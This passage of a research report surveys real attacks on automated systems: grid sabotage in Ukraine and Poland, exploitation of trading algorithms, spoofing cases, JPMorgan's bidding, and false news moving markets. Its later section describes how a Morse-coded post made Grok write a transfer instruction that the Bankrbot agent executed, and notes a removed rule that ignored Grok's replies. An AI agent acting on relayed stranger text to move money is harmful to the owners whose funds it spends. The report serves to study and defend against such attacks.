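| Poland, same day | Internal network of a large heat and power plant | Tried to destroy the data on its computers | None |
| Poland, same day | Industrial controllers at a smaller heat and power plant | Stopped a turbine and a water treatment system | None |

### Ukraine

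The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut. According to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's industrial security team, the attackers used legitimate credentials to operate the breakers remotely. They hit three power companies within 30 minutes of each other. At one of them, Kyivoblenergo, they disconnected 30 substations for three hours.

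The attackers caused the outages by operating the companies' own control software. Malware on the companies' computers helped them get in and slowed the repairs. Some early reports suggested that the malware had caused the outages by itself. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and the security trainers at SANS, rejects this because neither of the two malicious programs could have done it.

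The attackers also tried to keep the companies from learning what had happened by placing thousands of calls to one company's call centre, so that customers could not get through to report outages. Jamming a telephone line takes no knowledge of the grid, unlike falsifying meter readings, which might have served the same purpose.

E-ISAC and SANS think the three companies were attractive targets because their systems let operators open breakers remotely at many substations, a form of automation that doesn't involve machine learning.

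Much less is public about the later Ukrainian attacks. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Malware Reportedly Used* (2017) covers the 2016 outage and draws partly on public sources. As "reportedly" in the title suggests, the evidence was not firm. According to the security company ESET, the malware, Industroyer, can communicate with energy companies' equipment through industrial protocols. In April 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency team stopped an attempt to deploy a new version, Industroyer2. Such malware imitates a control system, and the equipment responds by fixed rules, as it would to a real operator.

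### Poland's wind and solar farms

The Polish attacks took place on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. CERT Polska, a national computer emergency team, investigated them and published an unusually detailed account, *Energy Sector Incident Report*, a month later.

The attackers broke into the networks of substations that connect at least 30 wind and solar farms to the grid. These substations normally have no staff, and the local grid operator supervises each one through a remote terminal unit, a controller that reports the site's readings and passes on commands. The sites' firewalls accepted logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication, and many of the devices behind them still had default passwords.

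On the morning of the attack, the intruders corrupted or deleted the software on the remote terminal units. Operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity. Part of the attack seems to have run automatically, but an ordinary script could have done it. The automated part went through the devices in order of their network addresses, and if it failed on one, it didn't continue to the next in that part of the network.

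A remote terminal unit would also be a good place to falsify meter readings. The intruders could replace its software, so with more work they might have made it send plausible false values instead of none. Polish operators typically require substations to communicate with them over a simple serial link, which makes it harder to break into the operator's network from a substation, but the link would still carry false readings.

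The attack in Poland therefore weakens one objection to false data injection, that nobody could tamper with dozens of separate meters at once. The intruders reached devices at 30 or more sites on the same day. *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, by Dragos, a security company that took part in the response, notes that such sites often share a standard configuration, so an attack that works on one can work on many. However, an attacker who gets into whichever farms have weak passwords can't choose where the meters are, and in simulations by Liu and colleagues, undetectable attacks were much harder without that choice.

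False readings from these farms probably would not have caused a blackout either. CERT Polska reports that the Polish grid would have stayed stable that day even if all 30 sites had stopped producing. An operator misled about whether the sites were running would have misjudged supply by at most their combined output.

Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, said the attack had come "very close to a blackout", as Antoniuk reported in *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*, but Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system had never been at risk. The UK government later said in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, which seems to be a confusion with the customers who get heat from the large plant. CERT Polska's finding is more reliable because it is based on an analysis of the lost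 capacity and agrees with the national transmission operator's view.

### The two heat plants

The large plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Between March and July 2025, intruders had explored its network, focusing on industrial control systems, and stolen its password database. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind the intrusion late in the year.

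On 29 December, the attackers distributed a wiper, a program that destroys files, to the plant's computers. The antivirus software did not detect it, but another security program did, using canary files, which set off an alarm as soon as something starts to change them. That program stopped the damage on more than 100 machines, and the heat supply continued.

The attackers then made small changes to the wiper and tried again the same day, which is the closest any of these cases comes to an evasion attack. ESET, whose software was on the machines, found three versions in all and thinks each probably failed. The attackers were using trial and error against a defence they could observe only from outside, much like a black-box attack with two or three queries. But the defence that stopped them was a fixed rule about files, not a model of the grid. CERT Polska also found that the wiper made no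 attempt to hide from antivirus software.

The same attackers used a different wiper against a manufacturing company that same day, and CERT Polska concluded that they had probably used a language model to write the function that overwrites files. The function's style didn't match the rest of the program, and some of its comments made no sense. It skipped parts of each file, apparently to save time, but was slower than overwriting everything.

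At the smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents, the attackers did interrupt production. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published on 8 August 2026, traces their access to one of the wind farms. The farm and the plant were not directly connected, but both had devices on a private cellular network managed by the local grid operator. The network let any device contact any other, and the plant's device still had its factory-set password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used such a network to reach industrial equipment.

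At about 7 a.m., the attackers stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and for the plant's process water treatment, and changed the passwords to keep the staff out. The staff started repairs at around 7:30, while the intruders were still in the network, and restored the plant before any customer lost heat or electricity.

Nobody at the plant realised this was an attack. Maintenance was under way, so the company assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska looked into it because of events elsewhere that day. Tusk had mentioned two heat plants in January (The Hacker News, 2026), but the public did not learn until August how the attackers had reached the second one.

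### Who attacked Poland

ESET attributes the wiper at the large plant with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group commonly linked to Russian military intelligence. It cites the group's history of attacking energy companies and the wiper's similarities to earlier Sandworm wipers. Dragos, with moderate confidence, blames a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm.

CERT Polska reached a different conclusion from the hacked servers and routers that the attackers had used, which matched those of another group, known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. It saw some resemblance between the wiper and Sandworm's tools but considered it too weak to identify the attackers.

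Britain and the European Union sided with CERT Polska in July 2026. They blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, and Britain treats Static Tundra and Berserk Bear as other names for that centre, according to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* accuses the centre of sabotage against Polish heat and power plants. Russia denies carrying out such operations. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that President Vladimir Putin called such European allegations baseless the month before the sanctions.

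Both technical findings could be partly right. ESET did not see how the attackers first got in, and suggests another group may have prepared the attack and handed it over to Sandworm. ESET confirmed such handovers in Ukraine in 2025. But CERT Polska believes one attacker was behind everything described in its January report.

The suspects are state services with large resources, and they had months of access to at least one of the victims. If they did not try to fool a learned model, the reason is probably not a lack of skill.

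### Why there are no known cases

The attackers may have found no learned model worth deceiving. The devices they damaged at the Polish substations were controllers, protective relays, routers and converters, which all follow fixed rules. The Ukrainian attack of 2015 is even weaker evidence about what attackers prefer, because a learned model was unlikely to be making important decisions at a regional distribution company at the time. The Polish attack is the only one of these cases from a period in which grid operators are known to use such models for forecasts and advice. Those models run in control centres, which the attackers are not known to have entered.

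The other likely reason is that attackers have easier routes. A saboteur who can stop a turbine by logging in with a default password gains little by misleading the software that forecasts its output. CERT Polska describes the Polish attacks as purely destructive and compares them to arson.

The cases are also limited as evidence because they all involve saboteurs. A trader who falsified readings to profit from electricity prices, as Xie and colleagues imagined, would want the grid to keep running and the data to look normal. Nothing would break, so no one would have an obvious reason to call in a computer emergency team.

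How much a lack of cases proves depends on how many attacks become public. Suppose that attacks of some kind occur independently, that $\lambda$ of them are expected over a period, and that each has a probability $d$ of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them is then

$$P(\text{no public cases}) = e^{-\lambda d}$$

This falls to 5% when $\lambda = 3/d$. If nine in ten attacks became public, the absence of public cases would be good evidence against an expected number above about three. If one in ten did, the limit would be 30, and if one in a hundred did, 300.

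An attack that blacks out a city presumably has a high $d$, since the authorities would investigate for months, though they might still find the intrusion but not the false input. If an attack only makes a forecast somewhat worse, $d$ could easily be below one in a hundred.

The attack on the smaller Polish plant suggests that $d$ can be low even for attacks with visible effects. The plant's turbine stopped, but the operators blamed a contractor's mistake. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* contrasts CERT Polska's advice to report unexplained failures with the European Union's NIS2 law, which requires less. A company that reported only confirmed attacks would have had no reason to report this failure.

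The evidence had also largely disappeared. The attackers damaged the device they had used to enter the plant so badly that a laboratory could recover nothing from it. Staff erased the logs on the turbine and water controllers when they reset the controllers to restart the plant. CERT Polska reconstructed the attackers' route partly from the mobile operator's records and partly from a router at the wind farm. The router ran older software that kept its event log when the attackers reset it. After more than three months of work, CERT Polska still could not say what, if anything, the attackers had done to two motor drives they had contacted.

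Network logs can show that someone reached a computer, but to prove that false data changed a model's forecast, an investigator would also need the data the model received, a trustworthy copy of what it should have received, and the version of the model in use that day. The Ukrainian power companies attacked in 2015 did not appear to have any way to continually monitor their control networks, which could have let the attackers stay for six months or more.

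Some cases probably remain secret. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the centre had handled more than 200 incidents related to critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, Holyrood reports. Very few incidents anywhere lead to a public technical report like CERT Polska's. US officials also released their first alert about the 2015 attack through a secure portal.

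Still, secrecy seems a weaker explanation than poor detection for the lack of reported cases. Large attacks are hard to keep secret because many people learn about them, and the security companies called in to help tend to publish their findings. Dragos and ESET both wrote about the attack in Poland, and either would have had a strong commercial reason to announce the first deception of a grid operator's AI. If a utility never noticed such a deception, it would go unreported without anyone hiding it.

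The lack of cases is therefore fairly good evidence that no one has yet caused a major blackout by fooling a learned model, but poor evidence about whether anyone has caused small, deliberate errors in forecasts or prices. It will become less reassuring if operators let models act on their own, or if they block easier attacks by replacing factory-set passwords and requiring a second proof of identity. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network. The network had no active defenders, and the models had some extra starting access. The median cost for the newer model was $168. If ordinary intrusion becomes that cheap, more attackers will be able to reach a grid model's inputs, but more will also be able to do damage without deceiving the model.

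## Court and regulatory cases of traders who exploited automated systems

Traders have made money by misleading other firms' trading programs. The court records and regulators' decisions are much more detailed than most accounts of attacks on power grids, and some list the trader's orders second by second. In the cases where it is clear how the victim's software worked, the software followed fixed rules.

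### How two day traders moved Timber Hill's prices

In the winter of 2007–08, Timber Hill was a market maker in several thinly traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. The firm, a unit of the US broker Interactive Brokers according to the news site Finextra, used a program to set its quotes. After each trade, however small, the program raised both its buying and selling prices if someone had bought and lowered both if someone had sold.

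Two Norwegian day traders who didn't know each other both noticed the pattern in how Timber Hill's automated system set prices. One of them later called the system "fairly obvious", Information Age reported, and said anyone who traded against it a few times could see how it behaved. Every trade with Timber Hill produced a new pair of prices, so the two had the same access as a black-box attacker who queries a model.

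Norway's Supreme Court described the scheme in *HR-2012-00919-A*, its judgment of 2 May 2012. A trader first bought a fairly large number of shares at Timber Hill's initial selling price. The trader then made a series of small purchases, each for fewer shares than Timber Hill was offering. After each one, Timber Hill's program withdrew the rest of its offer and quoted higher prices. Once its buying price was high enough, the trader sold all the shares back to it. The program lowered its prices during these sales, so the last shares sold for less than the first. The traders also did the reverse, selling first and buying back at lower prices.

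To see where the profit came from, suppose (with invented prices) that the program buys at NOK 99, sells at NOK 100, and moves both prices by NOK 0.40 after every trade.

| Phase | Trade | Price per share | Program's buying and selling prices afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | – | 99.00 and 100.00 |
| Large purchase | Buy 2,000 shares | 100.00 | 99.40 and 100.40 |
| Small purchases | Buy 100 shares, five times | 100.40, rising to 102.00 | 101.40 and 102.40 |
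| Resale | Sell 1,250 shares | 101.40 | 101.00 and 102.00 |
| Resale | Sell 1,250 shares | 101.00 | 100.60 and 101.60 |

The trader buys the shares for NOK 250,600 and sells them for NOK 253,000, a profit of NOK 2,400. The 500 shares from the small purchases earn nothing, because the trader buys and sells them at the same average price, NOK 101.20. All the profit comes from the first 2,000 shares, which sell for more because the small purchases raised the price.

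The program wrongly moved its prices as much for a purchase of 100 shares as for one of 2,000. If it had instead moved them by NOK 0.40 for every 1,000 shares, the trader would have lost NOK 1,065 on the same trades.

The scheme worked only in shares with few other buyers and sellers, and the traders had to finish quickly, often within a few minutes, before someone else's order broke the pattern. Even then, they sometimes lost money. Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances of manipulation and the other with 30. Before commissions, the first gained NOK 243,000 (about NOK 5,800 per instance) and the second NOK 156,442 (about NOK 5,200 per instance).

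The exchange noticed the trading while it was still going on. Its surveillance system set off automatic alarms several times between December 2007 and March 2008, and in February the surveillance department assigned someone to the case. On 14 March, one of the shares, Odfjell's B share, became so volatile that the head of surveillance halted trading in it. According to *Robotsaken*, a talk by a head of investigation (Kjøde, 2010), the exchange looked into well over 100 instances. The same three member firms were involved every time and usually accounted for 80% to 90% of the trading.

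### Why the Supreme Court acquitted them

A district court convicted both traders in 2010. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated NOK 270,000 in total. An appeals court acquitted them a year later, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two. But all five judges agreed that the traders' conduct met the legal definition of market manipulation.

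The definition covered trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Buying shares only to profit from a short-term price swing is legal, but the court distinguished this from the small purchases, whose purpose was to create the swing. The traders had risked real money, but the court held that genuine trades can also be manipulation.

The definition also covered trades that hold a price at an artificial level. The court considered these prices artificial because they resulted from the program's automatic response and not from ordinary supply and demand. It didn't matter that they lasted only a short time. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2011 that an artificial price need not last for any particular period. In that case, a trader held a share at €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares, and the price soon returned to about €80.

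Judge Webster, writing for the majority, nevertheless relied on an unwritten exception in Norwegian criminal law for conduct that the legislature did not mean to punish. Taken literally, the definition would also cover an investor who splits a large purchase into small orders, an ordinary practice that gives a misleading picture of demand by hiding how much the investor wants to buy.

Webster applied the exception mainly because of the market's own view of the conduct and the lack of harm. The court's experts and several market participants said the traders' methods were generally accepted. The traders had given no false information, and they were too small to do much damage. Because the traders usually bought less than Timber Hill was offering, the experts thought others in the market would not have concluded that the share was underpriced. The scheme had also removed an inefficiency, since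 Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way.

Webster also thought a firm might knowingly use a simple program that others can exploit, because the losses cost less than a better program. On that view, criminal law should not readily forbid other investors from adapting to the program's behaviour. Even so, Webster found the case doubtful. The traders had clearly intended to move the price and had no respectable reason for doing so.

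Judge Tønder, for the minority, would have convicted the traders. The statute had a written exception, but it required both a legitimate reason and a practice that Finanstilsynet, Norway's financial regulator, had accepted, and the traders had neither. If they had wanted to expose a flaw, they could have reported it to the regulator, but they exploited it for months until the exchange caught them.

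Tønder also rejected the comparison with a foolish human trader, because a person who quoted prices like this would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas the program could not correct itself and carried on until someone responsible for it discovered the error. Each round also showed false prices to everyone else in the market. The head of derivatives at DnB NOR, a large bank, had contacted the exchange several times, and swings in one of the shares affected the bank's products.

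The minority's argument seems stronger on harm. The experts saw no misleading signal to others, which is hard to reconcile with the court's own finding that it took a trained eye to recognise the pattern, partly because outsiders could not tell that one person was behind all the trades. A law student's thesis, *Grensen mellom legitime markedsstrategier og markedsmanipulasjon ved HFT-handel* (2015), also argues that if traders' opinions decide what counts as manipulation, people who mostly pursue their own interests define the offence. The majority's concern about punishing people for outsmarting a badly written program is still reasonable, but it is more convincing when the program's owner bears all the losses.

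The legal responsibility of the trading machine's owner remained unsettled. Kjøde reported that many people asked the exchange whether a firm that lets a machine trade has a duty of care, but prosecutors chose not to charge Timber Hill.

### Newer EU rules and a recent Norwegian case

After the acquittal, the prosecutor asked whether anything was now allowed in the market when the counterparty was a robot (Knudsen 2012, *Robotsaken*). Knudsen cited administrative sanctions and a coming EU regulation as reasons to doubt this.

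That regulation, the Market Abuse Regulation, has since replaced the directive behind the 2012 judgment. It extends the definition of manipulation from trades and orders to any other behaviour that gives misleading signals, according to Finanstilsynet's *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr MAR*. The regulation also gives examples of manipulation, including orders that start or strengthen a trend, and states that these can involve algorithmic and high-frequency trading. The written exception still requires a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. Norway has not accepted any such practices, according to Finanstilsynet's *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, which concerns a case about sham trades.

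Finanstilsynet fined a trader under the new rules for steering other firms' algorithms with orders the trader did not intend to fill. The decision, *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, describes this behaviour on 46 days between March 2024 and October 2025, in nine shares. It focuses on the ten clearest days, when the trader placed or changed 4,559 orders that met the regulator's criteria for misleading behaviour and made 231 trades in the opposite direction.

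On the morning of 12 August 2024, for example, the trader entered several sell orders in the shipping company Eidesvik Offshore within 17 seconds. Other participants undercut them, and the lowest selling price fell from NOK 17.96 to NOK 17.78. The trader then bought 4,000 shares at NOK 17.76, according to an order table in *Aktuelle vedtak innen markedsmanipulasjon* (Beichmann and Skaane, 2026), presented at a seminar in June. A second later, the trader began to cancel the sell orders. The trader then entered buy orders at rising prices, sold shares at NOK 18.08 about a minute after the purchase, and cancelled the buy orders.

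The trader placed or changed orders 644 times in the first 55 minutes of that day and made 33 trades. They bought 53,182 shares and sold them for a profit of NOK 10,189, or about NOK 0.19 per share.

Finanstilsynet concluded that an automated algorithm often responded to these orders, because the best price moved in steps each time the trader changed an order. The trader said such algorithms usually try to hold the best place in the queue up to a certain price. If so, a simple rule of offering a slightly better price than the best competing order, up to a limit, is enough to explain the response. A model trained on data could also have learned to do this.

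The trader argued that all the orders were real because anyone could have accepted them, and that they needed constant adjustment because the algorithms kept placing orders ahead of them. After two brokerage firms questioned this behaviour and warned the trader, the trader sometimes moved the orders to prices where they were unlikely to be filled instead of cancelling them. Finanstilsynet treated this as the same scheme.

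The trader could not rely on the Timber Hill acquittal either. Finanstilsynet pointed out that the 2012 case involved completed trades, while this one involved orders placed and withdrawn. The court had also applied older rules, and the regulator did not believe the market generally accepted this trader's methods.

This leaves open whether the two Timber Hill traders would lose today, but more recent cases about genuine purchases suggest that they might. In one case appealed to the Ministry of Finance, Finanstilsynet had treated an investor's small purchases at the end of trading as deliberate manipulation because they noticeably raised the price (Finansdepartementet, 2025). In another, it had said that the effect of a trade matters for the definition of manipulation, not the intention behind it (Finansdepartementet, 2025). However, these were administrative cases, and the 2012 acquittal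 rested on an exception in criminal law.

### Coscia and Sarao

The best-known US cases also involved orders that the trader meant to cancel. In 2015 Michael Coscia, a futures trader, became the first person convicted by a jury under the US ban on spoofing. He had made about $1.4 million over roughly ten weeks in 2011 with a program written for spoofing.

Coscia's program placed a small order that he wanted to fill and much larger orders, which he intended to cancel, on the other side of the order book. Other traders reacted to the large orders, and the price moved toward the small one. The program cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, or sooner if one of them began to fill or the small order was completely filled. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders were filled but only 0.08% of the large ones.

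Coscia argued that his large orders were genuine because other traders could have accepted them. In 2017, the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected this argument because he had designed the program to prevent that. The court upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence.

Navinder Singh Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from his parents' house in London. His program kept several large sell orders a few price steps above the best selling price and moved them whenever the market moved. The orders made supply look larger but were unlikely to fill. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016 and agreed to forfeit about $12.9 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

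US authorities said Sarao's orders had contributed to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. How much they contributed is disputed. The official inquiry that year emphasised one very large automated sale by an investment fund and did not mention Sarao. His case is therefore good evidence that spoofing can be profitable, but not that it can crash a market by itself.

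These convictions matter for the experiments on price-prediction models because the spoofing took place in some of the busiest futures markets in the world. Simulations suggest that spoofing earns much less in liquid markets. It may well earn less per trade there, but Coscia and Sarao repeated it often enough to make millions. Coscia misled firms that traded by algorithm, among others. Their programs may have used statistical models fitted to past data, fixed rules or both, and the verdict against him did not depend on which.

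### JPMorgan's bids in electricity markets

Electricity markets also use software that companies can influence without hacking, because the operator's scheduling program takes every power plant's bid as an input.

In July 2013, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale electricity markets, announced that a JPMorgan subsidiary would pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million in profits, a total of $410 million, over its bidding in California and the Midwest. FERC's investigators had found that the company used 12 manipulative strategies between September 2010 and November 2012. The company accepted the facts in the settlement but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

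The company controlled power plants that were usually unprofitable to run at market prices. According to FERC, its bids created artificial conditions that forced the grid operators to pay it premium rates outside the market. The scheduling software could rank the bids favorably even though the final bill was high.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how this kind of scheme can work. Suppose the software plans each day separately, and a 200 MW plant needs two hours to shut down. For the last hour before midnight, the owner offers to run the plant at −$30 per MWh, meaning it would pay to produce, and the software schedules the plant at full output. For the hours after midnight, the owner asks for $900 per MWh. At that price the software would no longer schedule the plant, but the plant can't stop immediately and produces another 160 MWh while it slows down. If the rules guarantee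 the owner its asking price, this electricity costs the operator $144,000, compared with $4,800 at a market price of $30 per MWh.

The software in this example correctly finds the cheapest plan for each day. The weakness comes from planning each day separately and from using a payment rule that the owner can predict. JPMorgan likewise exploited optimisation software and written market rules rather than a learned model.

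The JPMorgan case shows that manipulating the power sector can require less access than the work on false meter readings suggests. In the scheme that Xie and colleagues proposed, a trader had to corrupt the operator's readings to profit from electricity prices, whereas JPMorgan needed only its right to bid. If an operator used a learned model to predict which plants to start, an attacker could also influence the model through bids, though the operator could still check the resulting plan against the actual costs before accepting it.

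### From fixed rules to learned models

No victim in these cases is confirmed to have used a learned model. This is weaker evidence than it seems that traders haven't exploited such models, because prosecutors don't need to find out what kind of software the defendant misled. US law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel the order. In Norway, according to Kjøde, the district court stressed that the traders who exploited Timber Hill's algorithm were charged with misleading the market, not Timber Hill. A firm that lost money when its neural network was fooled could testify about the false orders without mentioning the network, and would have commercial reasons to keep it private.

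The Timber Hill program was unusually easy to work out because it reacted the same way every time. A learned model with hundreds of inputs would respond less predictably, so an attacker would have to pay for more trades to find a weakness. But the weakness would also be harder for the owner to see. Someone at Timber Hill could read the rule and change it, while the owner of a neural network might have to retrain it and then test whether the flaw was gone.

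Tønder's point about a program that cannot detect its own losses applies to any learned model that is trained once and never updated. A model that keeps learning from recent trades might stop losing money to the scheme, but it would be open to poisoning. An attacker could spend money on small purchases before several real price rises, until the model learned to raise its quotes after such purchases.

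The Norwegian traders were caught because they made so little each time that they had to repeat the scheme for months, and both the exchange's alarms and the brokers' reports picked up the pattern. An attack on a learned model would leave a similar trail if it earned equally little each time. If it earned much more, the attacker could stop after a few trades, and surveillance for repeated behaviour would have far less to detect.

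## False news and hijacked AI agents in real markets

On 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 share index fell about 0.9% in roughly two minutes, cutting the combined value of its companies by about $136 billion. The Associated Press and the White House denied the story, and the index recovered within minutes.

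This hoax proves that false text can move a market. People often cite it as proof that false text can fool trading algorithms, but it is much harder to show that an algorithm processed the text and treated it as true.

The $136 billion figure also overstates investors' losses. It is the drop in market value, which is each company's latest share price multiplied by all of its shares, and most shareholders sold nothing in those minutes. If a company has a billion shares and a million of them sell for $1 less than before, its market value falls by $1 billion, but the sellers receive only $1 million less.

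### Two later false stories

On 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts shared a picture, probably AI-generated, of smoke beside a building they said was near the Pentagon. One account had a paid verification badge and a name that suggested a link to Bloomberg News. The S&P 500 fell from just above its previous close at 10:06 a.m. to 0.15% below it at 10:09, and was up again by 10:11. The local fire department denied the story at 10:27, after the index had recovered.

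The third story moved prices much further. On 7 April 2025, with markets falling steeply because of new US tariffs, posts on X claimed that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had said Donald Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. CNBC repeated the claim on air, and Reuters then published it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500 had been down as much as 4.7% that morning and was briefly up 3.4%. It fell back after the White House called the report fake news.

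The claim seems to have come from a television interview in which Hassett gave a noncommittal answer to a question about a pause. Nobody has shown that its author meant to deceive, so it may not have been an attack.

One way to judge whether a story moved the price is to compare the move with what the index does anyway. If price changes from one minute to the next are independent, the typical move over $m$ minutes of a 390-minute trading day is

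$$s_m = s_{\text{day}}\sqrt{\frac{m}{390}}$$

where $s_{\text{day}}$ is the typical move over a whole day. The table assumes 1% a day for 2013 and 2023, and 5% for the turbulent week in 2025.

| False story | Approximate move in the S&P 500 | Time taken | Typical move over that time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House explosions, 2013 | −0.9% | 2 minutes | 0.07% | 13 |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | −0.17% | 3 minutes | 0.09% | 2 |
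| Tariff pause, 2025 | +5% | 10 minutes | 0.8% | 6 |

The moves in 2013 and 2025 are far too large to be chance, but the one in 2023 could be. By this estimate, the index makes a three-minute move of that size several times on an ordinary day, and more often in the first hour of trading, when this one happened. The picture may well have caused the dip, since the timing fits, but the evidence for this is weak, even leaving aside whether algorithms were involved.

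### Did machines read the stories?

Human traders were fast enough to have caused all three moves, although people usually blame algorithms because of the speed. The moves took minutes, and a person can read a one-line post and sell within a few seconds. A fall that began a tenth of a second after the post would be good evidence of automated trading, but public accounts of the hoaxes don't time the first trades that precisely.

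Algorithms were surely involved in the trading, because they handle much of the volume in US shares, but that doesn't mean the text deceived them. If a person reads the false tweet and sells S&P 500 futures, a program that keeps futures and share prices in line will then sell the shares. A market maker's program may respond to the falling price by withdrawing its quotes, so the next sale moves the price further. Both programs have reacted correctly to prices without processing the tweet.

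By 2013, some firms traded on news read by software, which mostly looked for keywords or scored a text's tone. Such software would easily have classed a post about explosions and an injured president as bad news, so some programs probably sold because of it. How much of the fall they caused is unknown. US regulators went through trading records to study the flash crash of 2010, but there seems to be no comparable public study of the hoax.

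The Pentagon picture is an even poorer test of whether false news can fool machines, because the image made the story convincing to people, and a program that read only text would have seen only the caption.

There is good evidence that the false tariff story deceived people, because journalists at CNBC repeated it. A cautious program that trusted only established news agencies would have ignored the posts on X but still acted on the Reuters headline. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%. A program that had learned from the false story to ignore such headlines would have missed one of the largest daily gains in the index's history.

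Since 2018, EU rules have required trading firms to record which algorithm, if any, made an investment decision. Investigators could use those records to separate algorithms' orders from people's, but not to tell whether an algorithm had responded to the news or to a change in price.

### How a coded message moved Grok's tokens

The evidence is much better for a theft in May 2026, because the program that made the payment was responding to text. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people who mention its account on X. Bankrbot is an AI agent that can send cryptocurrency when a user asks it to in an ordinary post. On 4 May, Bankrbot sent a stranger 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok's account.

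CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse code* reconstructs the theft from posts on X and the record of the transaction:

1. Grok's wallet acquired a membership token for Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot. This reportedly let the wallet make larger or additional kinds of transfer.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok that contained a payment instruction in Morse code.
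3. Grok translated it and published the result as a reply, which included Bankrbot's account name.
4. Bankrbot read the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

The attacker never obtained the wallet's private key, the secret number that authorises payments. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account can spend from the wallet. This is tolerable for a person's account, since normally only someone with the password can post from it. But Grok's account replies to strangers all day, so anyone who could get Grok to write a particular sentence could spend its money without the password.

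In computer security, this kind of failure has long been called a confused deputy, in which a program with authority acts for someone who has none because it can't identify whose request it is carrying out. Two programs were involved here. Grok was only translating a stranger's message when it wrote the post, and Bankrbot, which could move money, had no way to detect that the words came from a stranger.

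The attack may have worked so easily because the attacker didn't have to persuade either system to abandon its task. The order was for the kind of work Bankrbot normally does, unlike the hidden instructions that conflicted with an agent's trading policy in experiments.

Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing instructions to another. This fixed rule had prevented this kind of attack, but Bankr left it out when it rewrote the agent, and nobody noticed. The failure was therefore as much a software maintenance mistake as a weakness of language models. Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account and pointed users to a setting that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X.

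### Which details are certain

The theft itself is well documented, but several of the details that made it famous are not.

| Detail | What it rests on | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion DRB left the wallet | Public blockchain record and Bankrbot's own post | Strong |
| An earlier rule against Grok's replies was missing | Bankr's developer | Fairly strong, since it is embarrassing to Bankr |
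| The thief returned 80% of the funds | Bankr's developer | Moderate |
| Morse code concealed the instruction | Posts by others about a deleted message | Moderate |
| The membership token widened the wallet's permissions | Secondary reports, which differ | Weak |

The attacker's message is the most important missing evidence. It was deleted before CryptoSlate could examine it, and some accounts say it also used other tricks to disguise the text. It is unclear from these accounts whether Grok only translated a message or also followed an instruction to address the answer to Bankrbot. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* reports that the attacker asked for both. That would be closer to an ordinary prompt injection, though Grok would still have been doing what a user openly asked.

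The accounts also differ on whether the attacker sent the membership token to Grok's wallet. According to the database, the attacker reportedly did, which would mean the theft was prepared in advance. According to CryptoSlate, the attacker found the token already there. If the wallet could have made the transfer without the token, the token didn't matter and the theft took only one post.

The database entry and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* add little independent confirmation to the transaction record and the developer's statements. The database entry is based on two secondary reports and uses "reportedly" almost throughout. The OECD page is an AI-generated summary from a monitor that collects news reports.

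The tokens were worth an estimated $150,000 to $200,000, or 0.005 to 0.007 cents each. The thief reportedly sold them soon afterwards, probably for less, because selling 3 billion units of a little-traded token would have lowered its price. If the thief did return 80%, the remaining loss was about $30,000 to $40,000 at the quoted prices. Bankr's developer said the DRB community would discuss what to do with the remaining 20%, which some reports describe as an informal reward for finding the flaw.

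None of this uncertainty changes the main finding that someone outside both companies used text to make an AI agent give away real money. The attack needed no stolen password or broken code, and it is the clearest such case examined here. But Bankrbot wasn't deciding whether DRB was a good investment, so the case is evidence about agents that make payments and provides little evidence on whether false news can distort a trading decision.

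### Two events in March 2025

In March 2025, aixbt, an AI agent that posted about cryptocurrency on X, sent a thief 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000. Its maintainer, who uses the name rxbt, said that an intruder had broken into the dashboard that controlled the agent and queued two malicious replies there. Early posts had suggested that somebody talked the agent into the transfer with a reply on X.

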